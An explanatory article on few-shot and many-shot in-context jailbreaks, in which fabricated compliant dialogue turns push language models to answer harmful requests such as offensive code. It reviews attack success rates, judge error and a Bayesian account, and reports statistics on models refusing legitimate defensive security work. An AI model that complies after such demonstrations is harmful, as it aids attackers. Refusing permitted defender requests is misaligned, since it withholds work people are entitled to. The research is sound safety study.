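# Few-shot examples as a jailbreak for language models asked to write offensive code

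## In-context learning, safety training and offensive code

Large language models can write software for breaking into computers. Developers train their models to refuse requests for malware and other attack code, but the models do not always refuse. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce output that its safety training or other safeguards should have prevented. In a few-shot jailbreak, the prompt shows an assistant complying with several harmful requests, and the model may then comply with a further request that it would have refused without the examples.

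The effect grows out of an ordinary and useful property of language models, so the harmless case comes first.

### How examples in a prompt set a task

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as the survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) sets out:

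$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly picking a likely token and adding it to the text. Each prediction depends on the text so far, including the prompt, so anything in the prompt can change the output. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed throughout ("frozen", in the wording of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024)).

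Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed how much a model can learn from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, a few worked examples of a task followed by a new case. For translation, the prompt had several English sentences, each with its French version, and then an English sentence alone. The most likely continuation was that sentence's French translation. Each worked example, a request together with its response, is a *demonstration* or *shot*. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, and a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations in their few-shot prompts, because that was how many fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. Below, "few-shot" means a handful to about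 twenty demonstrations, and "many-shot" means up to hundreds.

The model has already seen translation in training, so *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner demonstration of in-context learning by using labels with no meaning. For example, a prompt might list reviews with "bar" after each positive one and "foo" after each negative one, without explaining the scheme. Given a new review that complains about the plot, a capable model writes "foo". With 16 demonstrations per label, the large models in the experiment did almost as well on nonsense labels as on ordinary ones, while the small models did much worse.

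Jerry Wei and colleagues also ran a harder test in which they swapped the real labels, so that praise was labeled "negative". They still graded answers against the true labels, so a low score meant that the model had followed the prompt over a strong association from training. The OpenAI model text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with all of them swapped. This result is about word meanings and doesn't establish that examples can outweigh a trained refusal, but it makes the idea less surprising.

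In 2023, only large models appeared to have this ability. Newer results are mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model tested, including some with little more than a billion weights, learned swapped labels from examples. But in *MatheMagic* (2025), which used examples that followed invented mathematical rules, GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples, while two models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights showed no clear improvement. Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, improved moderately and then got much worse past 128 examples. How much a model learns from examples seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the model's size.

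Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in few-shot examples with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell across 12 models. The examples helped by showing the range of possible labels, the kind of input and the format. This suggests that examples mostly point the model to a task it can already do, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats in-context learning as a way of activating knowledge from pre-training. But the foo/bar results show that models can also learn a new mapping from examples. A jailbreak may only need examples that point the model to a task, since the model already knows how to answer requests.

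### What safety training changes

A model that has only been pre-trained on a large body of text will continue almost any document, harmful or not. *Safety training* is the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that make it decline harmful requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer writes a detailed policy on what to refuse, derives human-written and synthetic training data from it, and trains the model or a separate classifier to refuse or flag whatever the policy prohibits.

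Safety training directly raises the probability of a refusal in situations like those in the training data. It has no step that deletes what the model learned about operating systems or memory errors. Researchers can test whether a model can still answer harmful requests by suppressing the refusal. Earlier interpretability research had identified a *refusal direction*, a direction in a model's internal activations that tracks whether it will refuse, which researchers can remove without teaching the model anything new. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) removed it from two Meta chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and gave them the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely reused test set. Automated judges counted most of the answers as harmful successes. So the ability to answer had survived safety training, at least in these small and now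 old models. No human checked that batch of answers, and the judges may have accepted some that were wrong.

Models also keep following patterns in their examples after tuning, though the evidence for this is less direct. Jerry Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions tuned to follow instructions. The smallest tuned model was 9.6 points better than its untuned counterpart at learning nonsense labels. When the labels were swapped, the tuned models did worse than the untuned ones, and none followed the swapped labels better than chance. Tuning can therefore strengthen a model's use of examples while making some trained associations harder to override. Instruction tuning differs from safety training, but the swapped-label result is a reason not to assume that examples always override training.

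Zeming Wei, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, formalize the general idea in a model where safety training shrinks the harmful share of a language model's possible outputs but never brings it to zero. They assume this and did not measure it.

### Attack success rates and their judges

Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works as an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. The judge may be a program that searches for stock phrases of refusal, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, another language model with written instructions, or a person. These judges measure different things, such as whether the model refused or whether its answer could hurt somebody.

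Wan and colleagues measured how much the choice matters by giving identical answers to eight automated judges. The answers came from the same two Llama models under an attack called GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 48 successes. Four of the judges compared with those labels as follows:

| Judge | What it checks | Successes missed (of 48) | Extra answers counted |
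|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | Whether a refusal phrase appears | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Whether the text is unsafe | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | Whether the answer clearly does what the request asked | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Whether the answer alone falls under a harm category | 35 | 45 |

Many of the extra answers in the last row were refusals that happened to mention bombs or weapons. The success rate also depends on the scoring rule. On one judge's 1-to-5 scale, it was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels are one person's reading, not ground truth. Their labelling rule counted an answer to a hacking request as a success if it gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't work, so a high success rate on such requests could include a lot of broken code.

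Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put judge error into a formula. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Then the rate one should expect to see is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It still reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because its mistakes fall differently. (The first figure corresponds to catching 90% of successes and miscounting 30% of failures; the second, to 76% and 16%.)

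The number of tries can distort a comparison even more. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from an earlier study, which sampled that many answers per request for its own method but only one for GCG, and reported success rates of 89% for its method and 31% for GCG. When they sampled 50 answers to each harmful request from Llama 2 7B, with a high randomness setting and no jailbreak, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

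The choice of requests also affects measured success rates. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that they examined included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of that set without any attack, which is weak evidence about their safety. Comparing few-shot prompts with another jailbreak, or one model's resistance to them with another's, requires keeping the judge, the requests and the number of tries constant.

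### What counts as offensive code

*Offensive code* is code written to attack a system, whether for authorised testing or for crime. It includes malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a particular flaw). Liguori, Natella and Cotroneo (2025) note in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* that generative models can now turn a plain-language description into working offensive code, which speeds up exploit development and lowers the barrier to entry for attackers.

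Offensive code is easy to confuse with *vulnerable code*, which is ordinary software with a security flaw, such as a login page that a model wrote carelessly. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, point out that many benchmarks billed as "code security" only look for such flaws in the answers to innocent requests, whereas a refusal test measures whether the model turns down a malicious request. A model could do well on either test and badly on the other.

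Requests for offensive code also differ from requests for security knowledge. Someone who learns how a keylogger records keystrokes still has to put that information to use, while a working keylogger is ready to run. Test sets have often mixed the two kinds of request. Young and Moody (2026) sorted several thousand existing prompts into these two kinds in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*.

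The definition leaves hard cases, and three of them come up constantly in security work.

A company hires a penetration tester to break into its network. The tester may need an exploit that works, because a demonstrated break-in calls for a different response than a theoretical weakness. An intruder could use the same exploit unchanged. It is offensive code under the definition, and writing it is legitimate because of a contract that doesn't appear in the code.

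A researcher who reports a flaw to a software vendor may attach a proof of concept, a short program that triggers the flaw so that the vendor can reproduce it. Young and Moody cite earlier work on how much disclosure helps get flaws fixed. That work supports open discussion of vulnerabilities more directly than it supports distributing working code, and a published proof of concept also helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

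A network scanner probes a range of addresses to find machines and the services they expose. Administrators run scanners to learn what they own, and intruders run them to choose targets. A scanner doesn't break into anything, so it either barely meets the definition or falls just outside it. Linder and colleagues offer a scale for such cases, based on how much of an attack the model would carry out. Checking a codebase for common vulnerabilities is a "minimal" contribution. Writing an exploit for the vulnerabilities found is a "meaningful" one, and also finding live targets and running the exploit against them counts as full or nearly full automation. A plain scanner would presumably rank near the bottom.

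### Why refusal is harder to judge here

A model can refuse many harmful requests based on their subject alone. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask a chatbot for a nerve agent recipe, so a blanket refusal blocks few legitimate users. In security, defenders routinely ask for the tools that attackers use, so a ban on the topic would block them too.

Linder and colleagues argue that a model can't in general deduce a user's intent from a request, since a malicious user can hide it. They also show that models give weight to stated purpose anyway. Three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for identical operations on a company's cloud storage and differed only in its preamble. Linder and colleagues therefore argue that refusal policies should be based on the technical content of a request, weighing the harm it could do against its value to defenders.

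*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders. It used 2,390 prompts from a sanctioned competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall. The rate was 30.5% for prompts containing attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% for the rest, and it reached 43.8% for system hardening, a clearly defensive task. Prompts that said the work was authorised were refused more often than those that didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreak attempts. The figures come from pattern matching on the answers and count vague help as well as outright refusals, so they call for the same caution as results from other judges.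 Newer models may behave differently, but the underlying problem remains, because a model that accepts every claim of authorisation is trivial to fool, while rejecting them all would deny help to people who are authorised.

Developers have begun to move part of the decision about whether to help outside the model. In April 2026 OpenAI added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, giving users who verify their identity models with fewer restrictions, after some of its security partners had run into refusals of dual-use questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI also describes a more specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised penetration testing and similar work that still met refusals under ordinary trusted access. Verifying a user's identity doesn't establish what they will do with the code. OpenAI can also see less about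 the user, the environment and the purpose when requests arrive through another company's platform, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. When the user is anonymous and the model has no outside information, it must decide from the prompt alone, and the user may have written all of it, including the examples.

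## What an in-context jailbreak is and how well it has worked

An *in-context attack* is a jailbreak that relies on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, followed by the request the attacker wants answered. A few-shot jailbreak is an in-context attack with only a few examples. The attacker makes up the example responses or takes them from elsewhere, since the target model never gave them. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights.

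The term comes from Zeming Wei and colleagues. In 2023, another group called the same idea "few-shot hacking". With hundreds of demonstrations, it is called *many-shot jailbreaking*.

An in-context attack has the same layout as ordinary few-shot prompting, but its examples serve a different purpose. In GPT-3's translation prompt, the English and French pairs showed the model which task to do. In an in-context attack, as Wei and colleagues point out, the examples may be unrelated to the final request, because they are meant to change how safely the model behaves in general. A prompt's subject doesn't determine whether it is an attack. An administrator who shows a model three firewall rules and asks for a fourth in the same format is doing ordinary few-shot prompting, since the model would have written the fourth rule without the examples. To show that examples jailbroke a model, a researcher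 therefore has to try the same request without them.

A pure in-context attack relies only on examples, so the model has to pick up the behaviour from their pattern. A different kind of attack tells the model to ignore its restrictions, or to play a character who has none, and needs no examples. Some experiments put both in one prompt, which makes it hard to tell how much the examples contributed.

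In an in-context attack, the attacker invents the earlier turns, whereas in a real conversation that escalates from harmless questions to harmful ones, the model writes each answer itself and can refuse at any turn. Anil, Durmus and colleagues sent the whole invented dialogue as a single query in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 paper led by researchers at Anthropic. They note that the plain attack requires developer access to the model, because consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't let users insert an invented history. The two attacks may still work in similar ways, since a model that really has complied several times also has those answers in its context.

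### From one demonstration to twenty

Wei and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and three small open models: Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. They picked 20 requests at random from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, obtained harmful answers to them, and used the pairs as demonstrations. They then measured how attack success rates on AdvBench and HarmBench, another such set, changed as they added demonstrations. They ran the whole procedure three times and averaged the rates.

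| Model | Requests | None | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | AdvBench | 0% | 0% | 1% | 46% | 79% | 81% |
| Vicuna | AdvBench | 1% | 8% | 45% | 87% | 89% | – |
| Llama 2 | AdvBench | 0% | 0% | 12% | 58% | – | – |
| Qwen | AdvBench | 0% | 1% | 43% | 50% | 55% | – |
| GPT-4 | HarmBench | 11% | 11% | 12% | 32% | 55% | 65% |
| Vicuna | HarmBench | 19% | 24% | 59% | 60% | 62% | – |
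| Llama 2 | HarmBench | 3% | 19% | 38% | 50% | – | – |
| Qwen | HarmBench | 9% | 10% | 43% | 46% | 53% | – |

The dashes mark prompts that were too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The open models had room for about 4,000 tokens, and Llama 2's long built-in system message took up part of its window.

GPT-4's attack success rate hardly changed over the first five demonstrations, but on AdvBench it then rose from 1% at five to 46% at ten. Testing that stopped at five would have suggested that GPT-4 was almost immune. Vicuna and Qwen were already above 40% at five demonstrations on both sets of requests. The open models' context windows couldn't fit more demonstrations, so it is unclear from the table whether Llama 2's rate would have kept rising. Vicuna's had nearly levelled off on both sets by 15.

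GPT-4 answered 11% of the HarmBench requests with no attack, and the demonstrations raised that rate by 54 percentage points, to 65%.

All four models started with higher rates on HarmBench than on AdvBench but ended with lower ones. This may be because the demonstrations came from AdvBench, the same collection as one set of test requests. HarmBench is the better test of whether the effect extends beyond AdvBench. But different judges scored the two sets, which alone could produce a gap.

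For AdvBench, Wei and colleagues combined a search for stock refusal phrases with the HarmBench classifier, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. This is more careful than using either method alone, since Wan and colleagues found in their comparison that the two tended to err in opposite directions. But an answer that both methods wrongly marked as a successful jailbreak would still count as one, because no person would review it. For HarmBench, Wei and colleagues used only the classifier.

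None of these judges runs code, and the published rates combine requests for malware with requests on every other subject. The 81% for GPT-4 therefore covers harmful requests in general, and the rate for attack code could be higher or lower.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

Few-shot attacks once had to fit into a few thousand tokens. According to Anil and colleagues, the longest context windows grew during 2023 from around 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. They asked what would happen if an attack used many more examples.

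They tested the attack in three settings. In the first, they used requests for help with malicious activities. A model with no harmlessness training had generated roughly 10,000 of these, spread over four categories from the usage policies of large AI companies: abuse and fraud, deception, illegal or regulated goods, and violence or hatred. In the second, they used yes-or-no questions that test for malign personality traits such as psychopathy. In the third, the questions were innocent but the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting the user, so the attack succeeded if the model was rude. A classifier trained to spot refusals decided whether an attempt had succeeded.

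Most of the experiments used Anthropic's own Claude 2.0. On the malicious requests, the attack didn't work at all with five demonstrations but worked consistently with 256. The success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. In the other two settings, Claude 2.0 adopted the demonstrated behaviour almost completely. The attack was less successful on the malicious requests. In the deception category, a prompt with 205 demonstrations succeeded 61% of the time.

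The zero at five demonstrations is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that five demonstrations barely affected GPT-4. The two studies used different requests, demonstrations and judges, so needing hundreds of demonstrations where GPT-4 needed twenty doesn't show that Claude 2.0 is ten times as resistant.

Anil and colleagues also compared models from several developers: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Around 128 demonstrations were enough to make all of them adopt the harmful behaviour. But this comparison used the personality questions, where a harmful response can be a single word. Agreeing with a nasty statement is very different from writing a page of working instructions, so the result is good evidence that models from different developers follow such patterns, but weaker evidence about serious misuse. It is weaker still as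 evidence about attack code, which wasn't one of the four malicious categories.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations. If this holds generally, it would mean that large models' greater ability to learn from examples also makes them easier to attack this way. Success grows with the number of demonstrations along a regular curve called a power law, and *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's summary of the research, shows a similar pattern on harmless tasks, which also supports the link with ordinary learning.

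A separate part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with HarmBench requests and its own code, and reached consistent conclusions. Anil and colleagues call this an unofficial replication. It makes a programming error less likely to explain the results, but it was not done by outsiders. The team also briefed many other AI companies on the attack, so those developers have known about it since around the time the paper came out.

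### Subjects that the demonstrations leave out

An attacker who needs a model's help with something probably can't write good examples of it. This would severely limit the attack if demonstrations worked only for requests on the same subject.

Demonstrations can also work for requests about subjects they don't cover. Anil and colleagues tested requests about deception using demonstrations that contained no deception. Some of these prompts did as well as the standard attack, while others failed. The move from AdvBench to HarmBench in the experiments by Wei and colleagues is a smaller change of subject.

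So the model can't simply be learning facts about deception from the prompt. More likely, the demonstrations show it that the assistant in the dialogue answers harmful requests in general. The model already had the knowledge it uses in its answer, much as in the random-label experiments by Min and colleagues, so an in-context attack shouldn't, on its own, make a model better at a subject it knows little about.

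Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, dispute part of this account. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, repeating each experiment five times with the examples in a new random order. They used 50 target requests that the models had clearly refused without an attack, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Success depended mainly on the length of the prompt, and much less on the subject of the demonstrations or their number within a given length. In some ranges a longer prompt made the attack less successful, which would be unexpected if the model were steadily learning from more examples.

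Kim and colleagues found that, on the Llama models, examples made of harmless questions and answers led to at least as many successful attacks as harmful examples did. They conclude that the examples only make the model more inclined to answer whatever comes next, rather than teaching it a harmful pattern. If they are right, part of what looks like learning from examples is safety training failing in very long prompts.

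This result is hard to use against Anil and colleagues because the main experiments also included an instruction that pushed the model towards complying. When a safe instruction replaced it, the models mostly resisted, except near the maximum length. The main experiments therefore measure the combined effect of an instruction and a long prompt, and they can't show that harmless examples would do the same alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that the findings may also disagree because their own examples came from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had generated new ones.

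*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) suggests, in contrast to the 2025 findings, that the content of the demonstrations matters in at least some settings. It studied models that accept more than one kind of input, such as images along with text. The success rate rose steadily with the share of demonstrations that were harmful, and harmless ones lowered it. If only length mattered, replacing harmful demonstrations with harmless ones should have made little difference. The models and inputs differ too much for this to refute the 2025 findings. Both explanations could be partly right, with content mattering more in short prompts and length becoming important in very long ones.

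### The failure on Llama

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, tried the attack on Vicuna 7B, Starling 7B and Llama models. The plain version worked on Vicuna and Starling but failed on Llama.

They then looked at the probabilities behind the Llama models' answers. Adding demonstrations made a harmful answer more likely, but the probability levelled off, and they judged the models safe even with a very large number of demonstrations. Both findings can hold because a probability can rise a lot and still be small. If the chance of a harmful answer rises a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a user will still see a refusal practically every time.

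This is hard to square with the table above, where Llama 2 7B went from 0% to 58% on AdvBench with ten demonstrations. A difference in judging is the first thing to suspect. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which tested other kinds of jailbreak, shows how far apart two judges can be on a Llama model: a rule-based judge gave Llama 3.1 8B a success rate of 40.8%, while a judge that read the content rated only 0.4% of the answers fully harmful. (Counting partly harmful answers as well, the second figure was 18.4%.)

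But a lenient judge probably isn't the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues also recorded a 50% success rate against Llama 2 on HarmBench, using the classifier that tends to miss successes rather than report false ones. Wan and colleagues found that tendency under a different attack, so it may not hold here. Still, the classifier would have to make an unusual number of errors to score a complete failure at 50%.

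The remaining possible explanation is that the experiments differed. The two groups may have used different versions of Llama, different system messages or different demonstrations, and any of these could matter when a model is near the point where it starts to comply. The change at that point can be sharp, as the table shows, with Llama 2 going from 12% on AdvBench with five demonstrations to 58% with ten. Anil and colleagues also found that Llama 2 70B could be jailbroken with about 128 demonstrations, but that was a much larger model answering yes-or-no questions. Testing both groups' demonstrations on one version of Llama, with one judge, would largely settle the matter. Until then, it seems fair to conclude that Llama 2 was vulnerable under some conditions, but nobody has established which.

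### Newer models

These results show what was possible against the safety training of 2023. The figures for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 describe models that their developers have since retired. Anyone can still download Vicuna or Llama 2, but few people would choose them for serious work today.

The plain attack with a few demonstrations appears to work very poorly against the leading models of 2026. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) tested it as a control on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, presenting harmful demonstrations as direct questions and answers. This format had reached an 81% success rate against GPT-4, but its success rate against GPT-5.4 was 0%. This was only one control test on one model, and the paper was promoting a different attack, so there was little reason to optimize the plain version.

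A much larger study supports the same conclusion. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, including requests for malware and exploits. One group of attacks rewrote each request in six fixed ways, one of which was few-shot priming. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful. Across all six rewrites, 80 of 46,956 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 of 46,956 against Fable 5 (0.04%).

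Those rates cover all six rewrites together, so the rate for few-shot priming alone could be higher. The number of attempts is exactly six times the number of requests, which implies that each rewrite was tried once per request. Even if few-shot priming produced every confirmed success, its rate would be about 1% for Opus 4.8 (80 of 7,826) and about 0.2% for Fable 5 (17 of 7,826).

The judges were strict, which explains part of the gap from the 2023 results. For one of the other attacks on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the answers that a first automated scorer had flagged. If the panel was equally strict on few-shot priming, and priming was responsible for all 80 successes, the rate before the panel's review would still have been under 7%. Even allowing for uncertainty about the judging, these models look far more resistant to the short attack than GPT-4 was in 2023.

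Anil and colleagues argued in 2024 that standard safety training was enough against short in-context attacks but failed against long ones. The claim about short attacks was too optimistic for some models of the time, given the effect of twenty demonstrations on GPT-4, but it fits the 2026 results much better.

The second half is harder to check because few-shot priming normally means a handful of examples, so the tests on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are weak evidence about prompts with hundreds. Recent work suggests that longer attacks can still succeed. In the 2026 study of multimodal jailbreaks, success rose with the number of demonstrations on every model tested. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that its defence substantially reduced success rates on open and commercial models, so the undefended rates were high enough to leave room for a reduction.

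Later variants of the in-context attack, such as *PANDAS*, aim to make it more effective. The paper that measured a 0% success rate for plain demonstrations on GPT-5.4 reports 58% for its own variant, so a developer who tested only the plain form could overestimate a model's resistance to the attack.

Resistance also varies within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says a team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow class of biological misuse requests, but more like ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributes the difference to companies focusing on certain kinds of misuse. These times aren't specific to in-context attacks, but they are a reason to be careful with any single success rate for a model. Attacks can have a low average success rate over thousands of mixed requests even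 if the model's safeguards are weak in one category, and whether attack code is such a category has to be measured separately.

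## A statistical account of why examples can outweigh safety training

Demonstrations can make a harmful answer likely again after safety training has made it unlikely. Wei and colleagues argue mathematically that a small number of demonstrations could be enough. They treat the prompt as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Nobody has fully tested the premises of their argument.

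### Two assistants in one model

A reader is given an unsigned transcript written by one of two hypothetical assistants. One complies with every request, and the other refuses harmful ones. The reader knows that the refusing assistant writes 99 of every 100 transcripts, so they start out fairly sure that it wrote this one. After seeing several harmful requests answered in full, they change their mind and expect the assistant to answer the next harmful request too.

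Wei and colleagues describe a language model in the same way. They write its probability distribution over text as a mixture of a harmful distribution and a safe one:

$$\mathbb{P}=\lambda\,\mathbb{P}_H+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{P}_S$$

The harmful share, $\lambda$, lies between 0 and 1. Safety training pushes it towards 0 but, they assume, never all the way, because language is complex and the training text contains toxic material. They add three premises about the two distributions:

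- A request is equally likely under both, whatever came before it. Only the responses differ.
- Earlier conversation changes neither of them. $\mathbb{P}_H$ responds to a request in the same way after ten demonstrations as after none, and so does $\mathbb{P}_S$.
- For any harmful request, the response that $\mathbb{P}_H$ favours most is more likely under $\mathbb{P}_H$ than under $\mathbb{P}_S$, by more than a fixed amount $\Delta$ in log-probability. In ordinary probabilities, it is more than $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely.

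Before any demonstrations, the odds on the harmful distribution are $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. By Bayes' rule, a demonstration with request $q_1$ and response $a_1$ multiplies those odds by

$$\frac{\mathbb{P}_H(q_1,a_1)}{\mathbb{P}_S(q_1,a_1)}=\frac{\mathbb{P}_H(q_1)}{\mathbb{P}_S(q_1)}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_H(a_1\mid q_1)}{\mathbb{P}_S(a_1\mid q_1)}$$

The request fraction equals 1, because requests are equally likely under both distributions. The response fraction is more than $e^{\Delta}$. Since context leaves both distributions unchanged, every later demonstration contributes another factor of at least that size, and the factors multiply. If $w$ is the harmful share after $k$ demonstrations, then

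$$\frac{w}{1-w}>\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,e^{k\Delta}$$

Safety training sets the starting odds once, while each new demonstration multiplies them again. However small $\lambda$ is, the exponential term eventually overtakes it.

Wei and colleagues turn this into a number of demonstrations. They rate the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1 and prove that the model's expected harmfulness comes within $\varepsilon$ of the harmful distribution's own level once

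$$k\ \geq\ \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

(The $\ln 2$ comes from a loose step in the proof. Bounding the remaining safe share directly gives the same result without it.)

To illustrate the bound with invented numbers, let $\Delta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the sum is $0.69+4.61+2.30=7.60$, so 8 demonstrations are enough. With $\lambda=0.0001$, it is 12.21, so 13 are enough. The attacker needs only five more demonstrations when the model starts out a hundred times safer.

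The table shows the harmful share along the way if each demonstration multiplies the odds by exactly $e$, about 2.7.

| Demonstrations | Starting share 1% | Starting share 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 80% | 4% |
| 8 | 97% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 69% |
| 13 | over 99.9% | 98% |

The safer model seems almost unaffected by four demonstrations but has lost most of its resistance by ten. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 showed a similarly sudden change between five and ten demonstrations.

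The match is only rough, though. If every demonstration multiplied the odds by the same factor, any five demonstrations would have the same effect. GPT-4's odds of answering rose roughly 80-fold between five and ten demonstrations but only about fourfold between ten and fifteen, and they barely changed after that. Some of this slowdown could come from averaging over requests that differ in difficulty. It could also mean that later demonstrations carry less evidence than early ones, which would contradict the premises.

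### Weak points in the premises

Splitting a model into two distributions assumes very little, because any distribution can be written as a mixture. The stronger assumption is that one component behaves like a coherent harmful assistant and has a weight $\lambda$ above zero. A language model gives some probability to practically any string of text, but that doesn't guarantee that it contains such a component. If $\lambda$ were exactly 0, $\ln(1/\lambda)$ would be infinite and no number of demonstrations would shift the model toward harmful behavior.

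The premise that requests are equally likely under both distributions is doubtful, because a harmful request is evidence of the kind of text it appears in. On a forum where people trade malware, such requests are common and usually get answers, so the requests alone might favour the harmful distribution. But safety training also shows a model many harmful requests followed by refusals, so they could instead favour the safe distribution. Wei and colleagues don't measure which effect is larger.

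Wei and colleagues don't measure $\Delta$ either. It could be far larger than 1, because a small difference in log-probability at each token adds up over a response of a hundred tokens. At $\Delta=15$, the bound would require only one demonstration even with $\lambda=0.0001$, yet one demonstration had no effect on GPT-4. Either $\lambda$ was much smaller than that or the demonstration provided much less evidence. The premise also covers only the response that the harmful distribution itself would favour, whereas a real attacker has to get responses from somewhere else, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

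The premise that context leaves both distributions unchanged is the hardest to accept. It treats in-context learning as a choice between two fixed assistants, but the experiments with nonsense labels suggest that models can also learn new patterns from a prompt. If the safe distribution also adapts, it will assign a higher probability to the eleventh harmful answer than to the first, and the eleventh will then be weaker evidence for the harmful distribution over the safe one.

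The conclusion could change completely if each demonstration adds less evidence than the one before. Suppose that demonstration number $i$ multiplies the odds by $e^{c/i}$ instead of $e^{\Delta}$. The evidence from $k$ demonstrations then adds up to about $c\ln k$, and the odds grow like $k^{c}$. With $c=2$, if the model is made a hundred times safer, the attacker needs about ten times as many demonstrations, rather than the five extra needed under the original premises. If the evidence shrinks faster, say as $c/i^2$, its total never passes a fixed limit, and no number of demonstrations can jailbreak a model with a low enough $\lambda$.

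There is some evidence that later demonstrations count for less than earlier ones. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tracked how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B learned from growing numbers of examples. The curves were S-shaped when plotted against $N^{1-a}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $a$ is a fitted constant. The original premises would give an S-shape in $N$ itself. An S-shape in $N^{1-a}$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, would result if the evidence from each example shrank as a power of its position in the prompt.

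Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested the Bayesian idea more directly in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They trained small models on artificial text from five known sources, so they knew the true mixture, and derived a formula for the learning curve from Bayes' rule. It fitted the curves about as well as a power law did. When they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law. But their formula is more flexible than the one above, because they added a coefficient that lets an example count for more or less than one full update.

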